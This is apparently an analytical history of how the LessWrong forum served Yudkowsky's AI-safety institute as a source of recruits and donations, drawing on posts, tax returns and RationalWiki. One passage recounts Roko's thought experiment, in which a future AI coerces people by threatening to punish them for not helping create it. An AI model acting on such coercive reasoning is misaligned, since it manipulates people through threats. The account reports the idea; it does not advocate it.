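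Yudkowsky hoped other causes would do the same. Each would teach a little general rationality and gain some of the supporters the others had produced. If a group refused to share its supporters, the people running any common materials could stop mentioning it. He wanted disputes about which cause deserved the most money kept to a separate subforum. He cited the incoming president of an unnamed organisation (almost certainly Vassar), who said it had had little luck telling people that its work was the best thing they could do, while the X Prize Foundation had done very well by telling rich people about a cool thing they could do. The institute didn't always follow this advice. A year later, it began its call for visiting fellows by claiming to be tackling the world's most important task.

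The restraint Yudkowsky asked for may also have been good recruiting. Suppose 1,000 people read an essay on human error and 3% of them eventually help the institute, while 100 people read an essay on AI and 20% of them help. The essay on human error produces 30 helpers and the AI essay produces 20, and the institute loses nothing if the other 970 readers of the first essay take up different causes. A forum that rarely mentioned AI could have been the better recruiting tool, so the subjects of its posts are weak evidence of how much recruitment mattered to its founders.

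The institute described the forum's purpose more formally on its 2009 tax return, in a passage that RationalWiki, a website critical of pseudoscience, quotes in its article *LessWrong*. The institute called the site an introduction to rationality relevant to "optimal philanthropy" and to many of the problems people must solve before creating a provably friendly AI. Charities use these returns to explain how their activities serve their missions, so the institute had good reason to stress the connection.

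In an exchange on LessWrong about hiring AI programmers, someone on the institute's side, apparently Yudkowsky, said that no job advertisement could find people with the skills the institute needed, and that "LW itself is probably as close as it gets". A sceptic asked how Ben Goertzel, who ran a company working on general AI, had produced a design and some working code when the institute had neither. Other teams were also building general AI, and had presumably hired people in the usual way. The institute's search was probably harder because it also wanted programmers to accept its arguments about the danger of AI.

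Yudkowsky gave a similar account of his motives in a 2011 blog interview with the mathematician John Baez. He said he had spent a few years failing to get other people involved before he realised that he had to explain the basics first. In his view, saving the world through AI research could not compete with an imaginary Society for Treating Rare Diseases in Cute Kittens unless people understood ideas such as scope insensitivity, the tendency to feel much the same about a problem however many victims it has. According to the November 2011 comment that prompted Wei Dai's question about researchers, Yudkowsky had spent years blogging partly to recruit a larger team.

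Recruitment was therefore an aim from the beginning, and Yudkowsky was open about it in his posts about the forum. But he also had other aims. In the February 2009 announcement, he wrote that if Friendly AI had not been a problem, he would probably have devoted more or less his entire life to teaching rationality, and would have started years earlier. He might have founded something like LessWrong even without an institute to staff. The institute's needs probably influenced what he taught more than his decision to start the forum, since he chose the basics he taught partly to prepare people for the arguments about AI.

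Yudkowsky designed LessWrong partly as a recruiting channel for the institute. He planned for some readers to join and for many others to leave with a useful education, whereas "pipeline" suggests that he wanted all of them to join.

In a discussion of the 2011 minicamp, one LessWrong user objected to even this much, arguing that rationality education should help people reach the goals they already had, whatever goals the teacher would prefer. Yudkowsky's plan only partly met this objection. It left readers free to choose other causes, but a teacher who hopes to recruit some of his pupils has a reason to choose examples that favour his own cause.

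### What the forum supplied

Yudkowsky told Baez that since he had started explaining the basics, the institute had been "growing at a better clip and attracting more interesting people". According to the institute's accounts, its income rose by about 45% between 2009 and 2010, which gives some support to the claim of faster growth. But gifts then fell while the forum was growing quickly, so the timing isn't enough to show that the essays caused the increase.

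LessWrong readers gave perhaps a sixth to a third of the institute's donations in 2012, and about ten of them had found paid work with the institute by the end of that year. This was a substantial contribution for such a small charity. The site was much more useful for raising money and finding generalists than for finding full-time Friendly AI researchers, the people Yudkowsky most wanted.

The forum also persuaded people to care about existential risk who then preferred to support another organisation. One user thought the community was probably right to care about existential risk but that the institute was probably not the best place to donate. Another said they would praise anyone who gave money to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, because it looked more professional. (A third user replied that both organisations were basically "doom-mongering".) A donor who took the second user's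 advice would help the cause without adding to the institute's income. The forum therefore had a larger effect on work against existential risk than on the institute, though nobody counted these donors.

By October 2013 the institute was trying to leave much of this work to others. In *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Open Philanthropy's transcript of a meeting between Karnofsky, Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and two AI researchers, Yudkowsky said he wanted to hold research workshops and leave as much community growth as possible to CFAR. He now hoped to gather a community of people who did research. Muehlhauser recalled that the institute had spent most of its history on work such as strategic research, community-building and rationality training, which other groups had since taken over.

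Muehlhauser had also found that technical research attracted very intelligent people more easily than strategy research did. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the visiting researchers, questioned whether mathematicians had the best skills for the problem. Yudkowsky's essays had prepared readers to follow the institute's arguments, but the institute now needed people who could solve problems that its own staff could not. A forum could still help find them, but working together for a week was a much better test of their ability to solve such problems.

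### What the institute controlled

The institute had considerable power over LessWrong. It paid for the site, its staff wrote much of the early material, and Yudkowsky could set rules and delete posts. Supporters of other charities could also post appeals, but they couldn't count on having a colleague among the editors who chose posts for the front page. The institute used its position when it exempted its first call for volunteers from the temporary ban on AI topics.

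Paying researchers was another possible source of influence for the institute. When Muehlhauser advertised for remote researchers, a reader asked whether posts that came out of their work should carry a standard footnote disclosing the institute's sponsorship. The reader thought the arrangement was wonderful, but suggested that a footnote would inform readers and be a courtesy to people who wrote well-researched posts for free.

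Another user liked the idea of labeling sponsored articles, but as advertising rather than disclosure. This user suggested a logo linking to LessWrong or the institute, because people who stumbled on an article might be interested and the links should improve the site's search ranking. A label could have served both purposes, but an advertiser would want it on the articles most likely to impress strangers, while readers most needed it on posts that praised the institute or argued for its views.

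The risk was probably modest in this case. The advertised work was mainly on psychology, and someone paid to summarise studies of habits had little reason to slant them in the institute's favour. A paid post about AI risk or the best use of donations would have been more worrying, because even a careful author might hesitate to criticise the people paying them. Regular readers knew who the senior staff were but might not have recognised a part-time researcher working from home for $14 an hour.

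Yudkowsky used his power most openly in July 2010. According to RationalWiki, a prominent LessWrong user called Roko had wondered whether a future Friendly AI might punish people who knew how important it was to create one but did not do all they could to help, such as donating everything they had. Roko reasoned that because about 150,000 people die every day, a benevolent AI would want to have existed sooner and might use the threat of punishment to hurry people. Some readers reportedly had nightmares about being tortured for not giving the institute enough.

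Yudkowsky replied angrily that publishing such ideas could give a superintelligence more reason to blackmail people. Four hours later he deleted Roko's post and all its comments, then tried to stop users from discussing the subject at all. Roko deleted thousands of his own contributions and left. RationalWiki is hostile to Yudkowsky, but it records that Roko came back briefly and agreed that the post should not be public.

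The deletion is strong evidence that Yudkowsky could control what people read on the forum, but poor evidence that he removed the post to bring the institute money or recruits. The post contained a disturbing argument for giving the institute all one's money, so a fundraiser who cared only about the next donation might have left it up. Yudkowsky may have been protecting readers, the institute's reputation or both.

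Other criticism stayed on the site. A month later Jonah S. posted *Existential Risk and Public Relations* and objected to Yudkowsky's claim that, if Yudkowsky died, Marcello Herreshoff would have the job of recognising another Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kruel asked for evidence the same month, and in 2012 Karnofsky advised people on LessWrong against donating. If Yudkowsky and his colleagues had managed the forum purely as a source of donors, they would have had much better reasons to delete these posts than to delete Roko's.

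Ordinary users also had some influence, and they often favoured Yudkowsky. One admitted to having earned karma once or twice by praising him without giving reasons, and was reluctant to criticise him for fear of a backlash. Another thought the praise was justified and pointed out that people also criticised him. This sort of deference can protect a founder even if he does nothing, and it is harder to correct than a bad rule because an administrator can't repeal it.

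The institute's staff also worried about the forum's reaction. In November 2011 Wei Dai urged them to explain their strategy in public, and Muehlhauser feared that readers without enough background would think the institute sounded crazy. He compared the institute to Scott Adams, the *Dilbert* cartoonist, who had found that readers sometimes gave up his comic strip because they disliked one blog post. Salamon admitted that she had said such discussions would take too long when her real reason was to avoid alienating people and starting conflicts. She agreed that a detailed discussion would alienate some LessWrong users, but guessed that this was not a good enough reason to avoid it.

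Her candour upset at least one reader, who thought the admission was worse than any particular strategy could be, because people would now imagine something horrible. Another replied that almost any opinion about the singularity would bother somebody. The staff could decide how much to tell readers, and Muehlhauser was cautious partly to keep supporters. But they did not control what readers concluded, or they would have had no need to be cautious.

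### The 2010 debate on the forum's goals

Users disagreed about what the forum was for. In *Self-Improvement or Shiny Distraction* (2010), Patri Friedman assumed that LessWrong's founders wanted to make people better at achieving their goals, and that some readers came for this reason. He considered it a failure by that standard, arguing that it did not teach practical skills and distracted people from doing things in the real world.

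Salamon replied in *Goals for which Less Wrong does (and doesn't) help* (2010) after talking to a man she called Jim, who wanted to help shape the singularity, or the future of humanity more generally. Friedman's criticism had affected him so strongly that he had blocked LessWrong on his computer. Salamon thought this was a mistake. She argued that people learning to sculpt should find clay and a teacher, because they can see whether their attempts work. But nobody can try out several long-term futures for humanity and keep the best one, so people who care about humanity's future have to become better at reasoning.

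Jim's own plan was to promote free markets. He hoped this would make poor countries richer, so that more people could get an education and some of them would then work towards a good future. One commenter counted eight separate claims in the plan. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole plan would have about a 17% chance of working. Salamon thought time on LessWrong would help Jim break up complicated questions in this way. She also suggested that people in his position often do more good by donating than by working directly on a problem, though she did not ask him to give to the institute.

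Kruel thought LessWrong's most important message was that people should care about the dangers of AI, and that the site had buried it under writing about less important matters. He suspected that everything Yudkowsky did was a means to an end. He thought LessWrong had failed to get its main point across if intelligent people could read the whole site and still not conclude that supporting the institute was the best way to help humanity. He later said that he had been arguing partly to see how people would respond, and that he did not really disagree with anything on the site.

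Another user referred Kruel to Yudkowsky's essay on the common interest of many causes, and somebody added that it was evidence against Kruel's theory. The essay was evidence against only half of the theory. Yudkowsky had written that he turned to teaching rationality because the institute was stuck, so Kruel was right that the teaching was partly a means to an end. But Yudkowsky had also said it was fine if some of the rationalists he created never took up his project, so by his standard an intelligent reader who supported another cause was not a failure.

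Several people valued LessWrong as a general site about rationality. Salamon told Kruel that it could make people better at judging which claims were true, and that this might help them more than any particular claim they found there. One reader credited LessWrong with a final break from religion, an intuitive explanation of quantum physics and a few real-life friends. It had also replaced two worse forums in the reader's spare time. The same reader had learned there that sensible people took the singularity seriously, so even someone who came for other reasons could pick up some of the institute's concerns.

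Others saw little conflict between the two purposes. One commenter thought research on machine intelligence was probably the most important way to influence the future of civilisation, and so did not find it strange that Yudkowsky thought so too. Salamon thought readers could both learn to reason and earn money to donate, because a fairly small amount of study could help many people a great deal.

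One user wanted something closer to a pipeline, in which people dedicated to improving humanity's future would send their résumés to a council of well-known rationalists, who would assess their abilities and suggest how they could do the most good. Another replied that an early version of this already existed on a website for people concerned about existential risk. Salamon was offering similar advice to people who emailed her about visiting fellowships, but readers had to contact her first. The forum had no procedure for picking out promising users and passing them on.

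The debate is good evidence that users did not share a view of LessWrong as a source of people and money for the institute. It can't establish what the founders intended, since users could easily have misread them. One participant had learned over the previous few months that some of the institute's loudest supporters on the forum held very different views from its staff. An outsider who judged the institute by these supporters could therefore have overestimated how closely it directed them.

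### Later judgements

RationalWiki's article on LessWrong, written after the forum's relaunch, calls the site a key venue for the institute's recruitment and fundraising. It cites two sources from the period, the institute's own 2011 list of achievements and the thread for the Tallinn-Evans challenge. These show that the institute recruited and raised money on the forum, but the institute was advertising itself in the list, and the thread covers only one fundraising drive. "Key" is fair for donations in 2012, though neither source measures how much readers gave.

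RationalWiki goes further and claims that Yudkowsky considers LessWrong useful only so far as it advances the institute's work. It quotes him as saying that a post matters in proportion to how much it helps to build a Friendly AI. A critic on LessWrong quoted more of the sentence, which continues with how much a post "gets people to participate in the human project". That standard is much wider and fits what Yudkowsky had written about other causes in 2009, so the shorter quotation makes him sound more single-minded than he was.

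The article also claims that LessWrong emphasised rationality to attract people who would otherwise have been sceptical about AI. It quotes a 2012 news story in which Vassar, in the journalist's paraphrase, "admitted" that the institute had learned to hide some of its more radical ideas. Yudkowsky, quoted directly, said only that plenty of people would be interested in thinking skills without necessarily accepting "the whole 'save humanity' thing".

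On the forum, the institute openly asked for money to prevent an AI catastrophe, and Yudkowsky published his agenda within weeks of the launch, so "hide" is too strong a word. But new readers had no particular reason to look for this information, and somebody who arrived in 2012 through an essay on bias could have read for some time without seeing any of it.

This strategy looks less important if RationalWiki is right that most of the forum's early users came from communities interested in transhumanism, including Overcoming Bias and older mailing lists such as SL4. Many of them would already have taken advanced AI seriously, without needing essays on rationality to persuade them. But for the two mailing-list communities that RationalWiki names, its article links only to the lists' own websites, which show that the lists existed but not how many of their members moved to LessWrong.

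After LessWrong was relaunched, one member told fellow effective altruists that it had traditionally been "a fantastic recruiting ground" for their movement and an especially good source of AI safety researchers. Someone who worked on the new site agreed that the rationality project had led a number of top people to work on risks from AI. Neither gave a count or said when these people had joined, so much of this recruitment could have happened after 2013, when more organisations were hiring.

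The first member also worried that this recruiting had hurt the forum. In this member's view, people who might have run rationality projects had gone to work on effective altruism or AI instead, leaving too few to keep the original community healthy. In 2009 Yudkowsky had hoped that causes would create more rationalists than they used up. If this member was right, the causes later took too many, though the institute also put money and staff time into the rationality training that became CFAR.

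Another participant doubted that LessWrong had made people much more rational, and thought it mostly attracted people who already thought clearly and then directed them to effective altruism. The known stories from the institute's early years support both possibilities. Muehlhauser was already interested in rationality when he found LessWrong, but Yudkowsky's earlier essays had changed Mike Blume's mind about religion.
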